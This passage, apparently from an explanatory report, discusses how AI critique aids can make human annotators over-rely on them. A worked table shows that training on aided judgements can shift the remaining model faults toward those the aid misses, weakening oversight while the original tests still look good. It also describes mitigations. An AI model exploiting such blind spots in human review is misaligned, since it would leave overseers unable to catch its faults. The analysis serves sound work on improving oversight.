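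Deference can also make annotators agree more without making them more accurate. In the peer-review study, four people who read the same AI critique of a paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, a much narrower range than the original reviewers gave. Four people are too few to establish an effect, but a developer who saw only the close agreement might take it as a sign of quality.

An aid can raise the total number of faults found while making some faults harder to catch. Suppose annotators working alone catch 30% of all faults. An aid points out half of the faults, and annotators accept its warning 90% of the time. Because they search less elsewhere, they catch only 15% of the faults it misses:

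| | Caught without the aid | Caught with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the aid points out | 30% | 90% |
| Faults the aid misses | 30% | 15% |
| All faults, half of each kind | 30% | 52.5% |

At first the aid clearly helps annotators find more faults. But if the developer trains a model on these judgements, training will discourage the faults that annotators catch, so those they miss will make up more of what remains. Once the aid misses nine faults in ten, annotators using it will catch only 22.5% of all faults, fewer than they would alone. They would still catch 52.5% in a test based on the original mix of faults.

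Not every aid has this effect. Quotations without a verdict did not make people worse on the sentences the assistant got wrong, and a general request to look for security flaws doesn't direct reviewers to particular lines. Developers can also ask annotators for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice, which reduced over-reliance in earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues. This takes extra time, but it also records what each annotator noticed alone, which can reveal faults that the aid missed and the annotator later dropped.
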